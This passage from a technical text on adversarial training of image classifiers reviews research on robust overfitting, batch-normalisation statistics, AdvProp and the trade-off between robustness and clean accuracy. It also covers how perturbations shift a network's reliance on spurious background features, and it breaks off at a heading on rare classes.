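These figures hold if the original images keep their distribution and each training set is large enough to represent it. They describe the data rather than the trained network. The network uses the same weights for all images, so a small share of unusual ones can still change its outputs on the rest.

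### Robust overfitting

Engineers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images tends to keep rising or level off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks can get worse on attacked test images as training continues, which they called robust overfitting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD at 8/255 and lowered the learning rate after 100 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly afterwards, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept dropping.

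Robust accuracy also fell late in training on the other three datasets. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%, although the final figure varied widely between the last few passes. In a rerun of TRADES, it fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain PGD training did just as well as TRADES when stopped near its peak, so the published advantage of TRADES came largely from stopping at the right time.

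Rice and colleagues then tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation. None worked clearly better than keeping the weights from the peak. The one partial exception was extra unlabelled data, which gave better networks at some points in training and much worse ones at others. Rice and colleagues chose the peak using the test images, which makes it look slightly better than it was.

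Tian and Mao asked whether robust overfitting is related to the induced distribution itself. They ran adversarial training and saved the weights at many checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they used the saved weights to attack every training and test image once, and kept the results as a fixed dataset. They then used ordinary training to fit a new network, starting from random weights, to the altered training images, and tested it on the altered test images. Because the data stayed fixed while the new network trained, its test error measures how hard it is to learn that checkpoint's distribution from a limited sample.

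On CIFAR-10, the average test error of the new networks rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% at the 120th. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. Robust overfitting set in over the same period. The same pattern appeared earlier in training on a reduced version of ImageNet with ten classes, where the error rose from 21.65% to 38.52%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust overfitting did not occur and the error of the new networks stayed low throughout.

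Their explanation is about how widely the perturbations spread. Take two random starting points within the budget of the same image, run the attack from each, and call the resulting images $a$ and $a'$. The local dispersion is the average squared distance between them:

$$s_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\|a - a'\|_2^2$$

If the dispersion is small, a training image and a similar test image still resemble each other after the attack, and what the network learned from one helps with the other. If it is large, the attack can send them in different directions. Tian and Mao turn this into a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between average loss on the training sample and on the whole induced distribution. With probability at least $1 - \tau$,

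$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{2K}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[s_t]} \;+\; \frac{2K\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{n}} \;+\; \frac{2B}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\tau)}{2}} + 1\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $d$ is the number of colour values in each, $K$ is a limit on how steeply the loss can change, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. Only the first term contains the dispersion. Both altered images stay within $\epsilon$ of the same original, so the first term is at most twice the second. Rising dispersion can therefore at most triple the bound, but the measured error on CIFAR-10 rose more than sixfold. A bound doesn't have to grow at the same rate as the quantity it limits, but this one is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

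The measurements fit the explanation. As training went on, the altered images moved closer to the originals on average, but they became more dispersed, and the directions of the perturbations spread out. Tian and Mao suggest that the network's decision boundary becomes more crooked as it memorises the attacked training images. The attack always pushes the same way when the boundary is straight, as in the linear example, but it can push two neighbouring points in quite different directions when the boundary is crooked.

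All of this evidence is correlational. When Tian and Mao strengthened the penalty on large weights, both robust overfitting and the error of the new networks decreased, but the penalty could have caused both. They didn't test how changing the dispersion alone affects robust accuracy.

The attack's use of the correct label may also explain part of this result. The attack uses that label even on test images, so early in training, when the perturbations are mostly alike, each class may receive its own recognisable pattern, from which a new network could infer the label. In the bell-curve example, two classes with identical pictures would become almost perfectly separable if the attack shifted one up and the other down. As the perturbations spread out, this clue would fade and test error would rise, even if the pictures were no harder to recognise. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would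 fit the same curves.

Other explanations of robust overfitting are also unsettled. Tian and Mao point out that one attributes it to fitting examples with a high adversarial loss and another to fitting examples with a low one. The known remedies reduce robust error by only a few percentage points, so there may be several causes.

In principle, a network can fit all its attacked training images and still be robust on new ones. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that infinitely many such networks exist, given good enough data, well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation level. The proof constructs these networks but doesn't show that gradient descent would find one. Shi, Liu and Cao also conclude that some gap between robustness on training data and on new data is inevitable.

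### Different statistics inside the network

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a common scale. A convolutional network computes many channels, each the output of one learned filter. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $g$ and shift $b$:

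$$\hat{x} = g \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

During training, the network also keeps running averages of the means and variances. After training, it may receive one image at a time, so it normalises with these stored averages. This works well if the new images give roughly the same statistics as the training images.

Batch normalization can fail when batches mix clean and attacked images. Suppose a channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 on attacked images. Half-and-half batches then have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.66, which match neither group. Normalizing with these values gives clean images a mean of about −0.3 and attacked images a mean of about +0.3, when both should be 0.

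Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, tested how much the stored averages matter in networks that had trained only on clean images. They replaced the averages with the statistics of the attacked batch and left the weights unchanged. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 23.1% to 46.6%. Using the batch's own statistics on clean images lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. They don't recommend this as a defence, because it needs a large batch of images at test time.

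Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, using an attack budget of 16/255. The network classified 20.9% of images correctly under an attack that tried to force a randomly chosen wrong label. When they removed the clean images from training, this rose to 39.2%. They suspected that batch normalisation caused the difference.

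To test whether clean and adversarial images come from different domains, Xie and Yuille gave a network separate batch-normalisation layers for each and shared all the other weights. The adversarial images produced larger means and variances. Using the adversarial layers, the network reached 38.3% accuracy under attack, nearly as high as a network trained only on adversarial images. Using the clean layers, it reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images. Xie and Yuille concluded that the two kinds of image do come from different domains.

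*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) reports an even larger difference in a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. With the layers for attacked images, the network had 87.93% clean and 52.13% robust accuracy. With the layers for clean images, it had 92.84% clean and 1.98% robust accuracy. The rest of the network was identical, but the normalisation layers include learned scales and shifts as well as stored averages, so the statistics alone may not account for the whole difference.

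The two-domain conclusion needs some care because it is based on statistics of signals inside a network. The attack searches for changes that disturb those signals, so two sets of pictures that differ very little in their pixels can produce very different signals. But the difference in signals is the one that causes trouble for someone repairing the network.

A network with separate layers can't detect whether an incoming image has been attacked, so it has no basis for choosing which set to apply. Waseda and colleagues always use the set for attacked images. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the choice by using a network design without normalisation layers. On ImageNet at 8/255, its 50-layer network reached 74.06% clean accuracy and 23.56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 59.28% and 13.57% for adversarial training with ordinary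 batch normalisation. A repairer usually can't remove the normalisation layers from an existing network, so keeping separate statistics during the repair is easier.

### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used separate batch normalisation for a different purpose. Their method, AdvProp, adds adversarial examples to the training data of a network that will mostly be used on ordinary images. For each clean batch, the program makes an attacked copy using the adversarial normalisation layers. It computes one loss on the clean batch with the main normalisation layers and another on the copy with the adversarial ones, then updates the network to lower their sum. The engineer discards the adversarial normalisation layers after training.

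Training this way raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Training only on attacked images lowered the clean accuracy of a smaller version, EfficientNet-B3, from 81.7% to 78.2%.

The benefit of separate layers depends on the network. When ResNet-50, a smaller network, trained on the mixture, its accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points with shared batch normalisation and rose by 0.4 with separate layers. The larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% even with shared layers. Xie and colleagues attribute this to its capacity, since a large network can learn both kinds of image together, and to their small perturbation budget of 4/255, which changes the images less. To measure how much the two sets of layers differed, they tested both on clean images. Accuracy was lower with the adversarial set, by 3.4 points for the smallest EfficientNet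 and 1.9 for the largest.

AdvProp also raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The networks that did worse in simulated fog after adversarial training had been trained to resist attacks, with a larger perturbation budget.

AdvProp is therefore a candidate for repairing natural failures but a poor one for repairing adversarial ones. It keeps only the clean normalisation layers, and in the experiment by Waseda and colleagues, the network had almost no robust accuracy with those layers.

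Ordinary augmentation can also create a gap between domains. Xie and colleagues added a third set of layers for images it had rotated, sheared or otherwise changed, and the smallest network gained another 0.3 points. Any added data that differs systematically from the original, such as natural images from a new camera, may need similar treatment.

### When the label no longer fits

Altering an image within a small budget nearly always leaves its original label correct, but it can push an image near the true boundary between two classes to the other side.

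*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case in which such images are easy to count. Each pixel is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the label depends only on whether the first pixel is above one half. A classifier that follows this rule makes no errors on unaltered images. An attack can change its answer on any image whose first pixel is within $\epsilon$ of one half. These images make up a fraction $2\epsilon$ of the total, or 6.3% when $\epsilon$ is 8/255. The classifier's new answer is correct under that rule, but it still counts as a robust error, and adversarial training would push the network toward the old label, which is now wrong.

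Real pictures rarely have such sharp boundaries. If six people in ten call a blurry photograph a cat and four call it a dog, a small change to the image could reverse those proportions, but its label in the dataset would still be "cat". Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), whose work Tian and Mao cite, regard this kind of label noise as a source of robust overfitting. A large network can lower its training loss by memorising the doubtful labels, but this doesn't help it classify new images.

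A repairer can check for this by asking people to label a sample of the altered images without seeing the original labels. If their answers match the original labels less often than they do for unaltered images, the budget is too large for at least some of the data.

### Off the natural data or in its thin regions

Researchers disagree about where adversarial examples lie relative to natural images. Some think they lie outside the natural data. Random pixel values almost always look like static, so natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. If someone photographs a cup while slowly turning it, the pictures trace a thin curve through that space. A thin curve or surface like this is called a manifold. On this view, the attack pushes an image off the manifold, into a region where the network had no training data.

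The other view is that adversarial examples lie inside the natural distribution, but in regions of such low probability that a training set almost never contains a sample from them. Tian and Mao, who take this view, assume that a natural image is a fully robust image plus random noise of the same size as the perturbation budget, so ordinary noise could in principle produce an adversarial example but would hardly ever do so.

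On-manifold adversarial training offers a test of whether adversarial examples are purely a problem of images outside the natural data. An ordinary attack can change any pixel, but an on-manifold attack is restricted to natural-looking changes, for example by changing the input of a generative model that produces the image. If every error disappeared under this restriction, the problem would lie purely outside the natural data.

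*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but that others exist on it. Training against the on-manifold examples improved accuracy on new natural images. This makes sense because an on-manifold example is an image that could have appeared in the test set. The study also found evidence that, for a given network, improving accuracy on new images, for example by adding training data, doesn't reduce robustness to ordinary attacks.

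So the first view seems right about most ordinary attacks, but the manifold in such a test is often an approximation from a generative model, and any natural image the model can't generate counts as off the manifold. Camera noise also moves a photograph slightly off a perfectly thin manifold. If the definition of natural images includes noise, the manifold has some thickness and the two views nearly agree.

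For someone repairing a network, the choice between the two views matters less than it may seem, because under either one, collecting more photographs won't supply training data for the region where attacked images lie. In the bell-curve example, every image has some probability, as the second view requires, but only about two natural images in a trillion lie as far along the direction of the shift as the average attacked image. On-manifold training is closer to adding natural images, though a generator still can't be relied on for rare cases.

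### Learning to recognise the added data

If added images share a visible style, a network can learn the style instead of correcting its errors. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) encountered this problem in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* with fooling images, which look like abstract patterns or static to a person but which a network labels as a familiar object with high confidence. An evolutionary algorithm produces these images by making random changes to a population of images and keeping those that raise the network's confidence. Unlike adversarial examples, fooling images don't start from a natural image. The retraining experiments used images generated by small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, so they tended to be regular and symmetrical.

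To attempt the repair, Nguyen and colleagues put the fooling images into a new class and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved new fooling images against that network. On handwritten digits, the repair failed. After 15 rounds, when the new class made up a quarter of the training data, evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the latest network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

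On ImageNet, the repair seemed to work with 9,000 fooling images in the training set, about seven times the size of an ordinary class. The median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Adding fewer fooling images had not worked.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested what the network had learned on 70 images from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures with the same kind of formula and keep the ones they like. People can recognise many of these images as particular objects, and the network had not been trained on any like them. It put 45 of the 70 in the fooling class. It had learned to recognise pictures made by this kind of formula, whether or not they showed anything. That protects the network against this one method of making fooling images, but also makes it reject recognisable pictures in the same style. They suspect that the repair failed on digits because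 these patterns are harder to tell apart from simple strokes than from photographs.

Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so it doesn't directly reward a network for detecting altered images. But the results with separate batch normalisation suggest that the network can use the difference between clean and altered images, and doing so helps it predict the label when the perturbation depends on the label. The same can happen with natural images. If all the added pictures of half-hidden cars come from one camera, the camera's colour balance becomes a spurious feature, and good results on more pictures from that camera are weak evidence that the network will recognise other half-hidden cars.

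### Robustness depends on the input distribution

Adversarial training changes the distribution a network learns from, but the original distribution also limits how robust the network can become. When Ding and colleagues wrote, networks' clean accuracy on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs differed by at most three percentage points. Yet with the same type of training, robust accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and only 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about a tenth of that budget.

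A simple case from Ding and colleagues shows how this can happen even to a perfect classifier. If the label depends on the first pixel, an attack at 8/255 succeeds on 6.3% of images. If the label instead depends on whether the average of all 3,072 values is above one half, the classifier still makes no errors on unaltered images. But the averages of such images all lie very close to one half, and the attack can move them by 8/255, so by Ding and colleagues' formula it succeeds on at least 91% of the images.

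They also prove that when images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values and ten labels are equally common, any classifier with perfect clean accuracy can be fooled on at least 94% of images by changes within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Natural images are far from evenly spread, and the way data is distributed can greatly affect robustness. Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel in MNIST to 0 or 1, which leaves the digits readable, and trained a network with a method that proves its robustness. Its proven robust error was 3.00%, with 97.65% clean accuracy. On the original digits, the lowest proven robust error the same method reached was 37.70%. A likely reason is that rounding puts every pixel as far as possible from the midpoint, so a small change can't make black look like white.

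To test the effect more gradually, they blurred the MNIST digits by different amounts and pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 toward black and white. For a pixel value $x$ and a saturation level $p$, the new value is

$$\text{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

At $p = 2$ the pixel values don't change. At $p = 4$, values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.28 and 0.72, so the difference between them more than doubles while the perturbation budget stays at 8/255. Values near black move closer together, as do values near white. The pictures remain recognisable throughout.

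Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version and tested them on that same version, so the training and test data came from the same distribution. Ordinarily trained networks had similar clean accuracy on all versions, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied substantially between versions. Ding and colleagues examined possible causes, including the distance between classes, but found no complete explanation.

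The robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 also depended on the setting for gamma correction, a routine image-processing step that brightens or darkens the middle tones. If a repairer changes the camera's processing along with the network, robust accuracy could therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the repair. The repairer should compare the old and new networks on images processed in the same way.

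## What the repair does to performance on ordinary images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2019) compared two networks on CIFAR-10. The ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, and the adversarially trained one classified 87.3% correctly. If the second network had been a repaired version of the first, the repair would have caused new errors on at least 7.9% of the test images.

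Both networks classified every unaltered training image correctly, but the adversarially trained one did worse on new images. The comparison is good evidence that training on altered images causes this drop in accuracy, since that is the main difference between the two networks, but it doesn't show why. The drop isn't inevitable, because AdvProp raised accuracy on unaltered images with a small perturbation budget and separate normalisation layers.

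### Accurate features that an attack can reverse

One explanation is that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one rely on different features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, show this with a simple model of the data. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature is strong, and $d$ others are weak:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

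Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a mean of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose $p$ is 0.95, there are 10,000 weak features, and $\eta$ is 0.03. One weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and it predicts the label correctly 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training therefore uses the weak features.

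An attack that can change each feature by 0.06 moves the mean of every weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier using only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training of a linear classifier leads to this solution, which lowers clean accuracy by almost five points.

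No other classifier can avoid the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ at 0.95 this bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The limit exists because the attack makes an input with label +1 and a strong feature of +1 look exactly like a clean input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the clean input right must therefore get the attacked one wrong. More training data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

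In this model, clean accuracy falls because of the changed distribution: the attack makes the weak features useless, so training stops using them. To see whether real images behave similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST digits. They got a robust classifier without adversarial training by using only pixels that correlate fairly well with the label. Adding the weaker pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. The trade-off therefore depended on which features the classifier used, but the experiment covered only linear classifiers on digits.

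### Correct examples that make predictions worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, because people recognise photographs despite changes too small to notice. They think networks lose clean accuracy because they have too little training data. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore.

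The data explanation is surprising because an altered image with a correct label adds information, but a small calculation shows how it can still do harm. Suppose the true rule multiplies three features by the weights (1, 0, 1) and adds the results. The training data contains one input, (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 1. Many rules fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 1). It gets the first weight wrong by 1 and the other two right.

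The learner is then given a second example, the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. If the average square of the second feature is 10 and that of the first is 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The added example makes this learner worse whenever the second feature's average square is more than three times the first's. With enough added examples to determine all three weights, the error would disappear.

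The 2019 paper gives a version closer to adversarial training. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output for each is the number itself. Inputs slightly above or below a whole number are rare and have the same output as that number, so the correct function is a staircase. Ordinary training on 40 examples fits a straight line, which is nearly right everywhere. Robust training must also keep the output flat around each training example. With only 40 examples, it produces a staircase that is badly wrong where training examples are sparse. With 25,000, it learns the correct staircase and does better than the straight line.

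The added points cause the loss in both cases, since they are the only difference between the two ways of training. Poor optimisation can't explain it, because a standard algorithm can reliably solve both problems.

### Testing the two explanations with more data

The explanations predict different results as the training set grows. The gap in clean accuracy should persist even with unlimited data if accurate classifiers need fragile features, but it should close if the cause is too few training examples.

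The two groups got opposite results when they varied the number of training images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it with many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. On MNIST, their adversarially trained network had a lower error than the ordinary one. They attribute this to a different starting point, which made training work better. That difference may explain the disagreement about MNIST, but it doesn't explain the opposite trends on CIFAR-10.

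Both trends could be real. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, concurrent work by Min and colleagues found a case where the gap first grows with more data and then disappears. If the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the gap never closes. Min and colleagues tested this only in simulations, and neither group's CIFAR-10 experiments went beyond the dataset's 50,000 labelled training images, so claims about unlimited data are extrapolations.

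Adding unlabelled images allows a larger test. In robust self-training, an ordinary network trained on the labelled images assigns labels to the unlabelled ones, and a new network then trains adversarially on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues did this in 2020 with 500,000 unlabelled images, using the same network design throughout and a budget of 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
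|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD adversarial training, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the unlabelled images, the gap between ordinary and PGD training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, measured fairly against the 96.4% network, which had the same extra images. Lack of data therefore seems to explain a good part of the loss on CIFAR-10, but more than half of the loss remained with eleven times as many images. Fragile features or a need for still more data could explain the rest.

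The extra images helped only when the new network also had to match the ordinary network's labels on them. Another method used the same images but rewarded the network only for giving the same answer before and after an attack. That network's clean accuracy was 83.2%, lower than without the extra images. In a repair, the old network can supply the labels, which also encourages the new one to keep the old answers. The engineer should leave out unlabelled images of the kind the old network gets wrong, or label them by hand, because otherwise the new network will learn the same mistakes.

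The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of alteration. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a smaller network on rotated and shifted images, picking the worst of ten random alterations each time, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust accuracy against these alterations rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, offers a third explanation, that the network may be too simple. He constructs distributions on which a simple classifier can be accurate and even withstand random noise, but only a much more complex one can resist attack. Raghunathan and colleagues reply that adversarially trained networks reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images, so they must be complex enough. But fitting 50,000 images and slightly altered versions of them may take a less complex network than classifying all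 possible images robustly, so this reply may not rule out Nakkiran's explanation.

### The loss in 2025 and 2026

Newer training methods have hardly reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary images when they use no extra images. In *Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, Wang and colleagues combine smaller perturbations near the decision boundary with a new term in the loss function. Their method makes two augmented versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The new term rewards the network when its output on the blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions.

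On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' network reached 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain PGD training gave 87.49% and 50.96%. They give no figure for ordinary training, but the 95.2% network in the table has the same design. Compared with that network, theirs lost about 7.7 points of clean accuracy, almost the same as in 2019, although the comparison is approximate because the training differed. A second version of their method raised robust accuracy to 52.10% but lowered clean accuracy to 82.80%.

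The same paper also compared methods on a smaller network. Its own method had 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy, compared with 82.27% and 50.75% for RPAT, a method published in 2025. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its method had higher clean accuracy than PIAT, another 2025 method (58.53% compared with 56.04%), but slightly lower robust accuracy (25.65% compared with 26.09%).

The best network on RobustBench does much better, with clean accuracy only about one point below that of the leaderboard's ordinary network. But it is far larger, so part of its accuracy may come from its size. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same data, would probably also score higher than the smaller ordinary network.

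Wang and colleagues' experiment with weaker attacks near the decision boundary provides the best evidence on photographs linking the loss in performance to particular altered images. It suggests that at least some of the loss comes from perturbations that don't make the network more robust.

### Why an attack can push a network towards the background

The repair can also make a network rely more on spurious features without lowering its clean accuracy. Suppose most cars in the training data are on roads. The car's shape is a core feature, which determines the label, and the road is a spurious feature. If the network relies more on roads after the repair, it can keep its clean accuracy when the test images also show cars on roads, but it will do worse on a car in a field.

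Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why adversarial training could have this effect. They study a linear model that predicts a number from core and spurious features, although the correct answer depends only on the core ones. If the model has weights $\theta$ and an average squared error of $\sigma_\theta^2$ on clean data, its average loss under attack is

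$$\sigma_\theta^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\,\|\theta\|_q + \epsilon^2\,\|\theta\|_q^2$$

The attack's norm determines how the size of the weights, $\|\theta\|_q$, is measured. For an $\ell_2$ attack, it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. For an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest absolute weight. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training can lower the loss by reducing this size, even if the clean error rises a little.

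Suppose an image has one core feature and one background feature, and the two nearly always have the same value. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the core feature, while a model with weights (0.5, 0.5) uses both and makes almost the same predictions. An $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.1 can change the first model's output by 0.1 but the second's by only 0.071. An $\ell_1$ attack with the same budget can change them by 0.1 and 0.05. Splitting the weight between the core feature and the background therefore makes the model more robust to both attacks.

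An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change both features by the full 0.1, so it can change either model's output by 0.1, and using the background gives no advantage. The background does give an advantage if its feature has larger values. For example, if they are three times as large, the weights (0, 0.33) give nearly the same predictions using the background alone, and the attack can change the output by only 0.033. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Reliance on the spurious features grew with the attack budget under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, but under $\ell_\infty$ attacks it grew only when those features had a larger scale.

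They then broke the correlation between the core and spurious features in the test data. Performance consistently fell more for models that used all the features than for models given only the core ones. In this setting, the changed training distribution clearly causes the reliance on spurious features. Core and spurious features are harder to separate in real images because object and background can share pixels and visual patterns.

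### Twenty adversarially trained networks

To test the theory on images, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same two designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Each of the 20 was trained against either $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with five budgets for each attack type.

ImageNet-9 is a set of ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes. In some versions, each object is placed on a new background, taken either from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. The difference in accuracy between these two versions measures how much a network relies on the background to identify the class. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks showed a larger difference than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks did. In the ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, random backgrounds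 reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% in the ordinary ResNet-50.

Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on these pictures, then measured how much accuracy fell when bird and background didn't match. Accuracy fell more than it did for the corresponding ordinary network in all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks.

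Moayeri and colleagues added noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture in two more datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, and compared the losses in accuracy. Networks trained with larger $\ell_2$ budgets were less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise on its surroundings. Networks trained with $\ell_\infty$ attacks showed the same effect on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000. The researchers suspect that with so many classes, a small change is enough to make a background suggest the wrong one, so backgrounds offer less protection.

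The evidence for $\ell_2$ training is strong because the tests change the background directly and the effect grows almost steadily with the budget. For $\ell_\infty$ training, the more common choice, the results of five out of ten and six out of ten are close to chance. None of these tests shows that the networks use the background for the reason the theory gives.

Another experiment supports that reason more directly. Moayeri and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that partly predicted the class. They varied the strength of the link between tint and class, and kept it the same in the training and test images. A stronger link raised clean accuracy, but it raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. A spurious feature can therefore make a network more robust, as long as it still predicts the label when the network is in use.

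### When perturbations reduce reliance on the background

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which perturbations have the opposite effect. They replaced adversarial training with a simpler two-stage process. They first trained a linear classifier on clean data and used its gradients to perturb every training example once, then trained a second classifier on the perturbed examples. They tested both classifiers on balanced clean data, in which the spurious feature matches the label half the time.

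Their data has one core feature and one spurious feature. Each forms two bell-shaped clusters, one on either side of zero. Separability measures how easily a classifier can tell the clusters apart. When a feature is a single number, its separability is the square of the distance from zero to the centre of a cluster, measured in standard deviations. A classifier using only that feature can identify the correct cluster 84% of the time if the separability is 1, and 98% of the time if it is 4. The strength of the spurious correlation, $\zeta$, is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label.

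They found that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can improve accuracy on the balanced data in two situations:

- The spurious correlation is moderate. The improvement then occurs across a broad range of separabilities.
- The spurious correlation is strong, but the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one.

When the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate, both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations can lower accuracy on the balanced data. The $\ell_2$ perturbations brought no consistent improvement in any experiment.

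A rough calculation shows why. Suppose both features have cluster centres at 1 and −1, and the spurious feature matches the label in 60% of the training examples. The core feature times the label then averages 1, and the spurious feature times the label averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.1 lowers both averages by 0.1, which is a tenth of the core feature's average and half of the spurious feature's. The second classifier may therefore rely more on the core feature. If instead the spurious feature has centres at 2 and −2 and matches the label 95% of the time, its average falls from 1.8 to 1.7, a smaller relative loss than the core feature's. An $\ell_2$ perturbation changes the feature with the larger weight more, so if the first classifier relies mainly on the core feature, most of the perturbation falls there.

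These results fit the theory of Moayeri and colleagues, in which $\ell_\infty$ training also favours features with a larger scale. The two-stage design also shows that the changed data is responsible, since the second classifier trains in the ordinary way on a fixed set of perturbed examples. Perturbing the examples afresh at every step gave similar results. However, all the experiments use linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features, and the separability of a car or a road in photographs is hard to measure. An engineer can't yet use these conditions to predict the outcome of a repair, but can test the old and new networks on images with swapped backgrounds.

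### Rare classes

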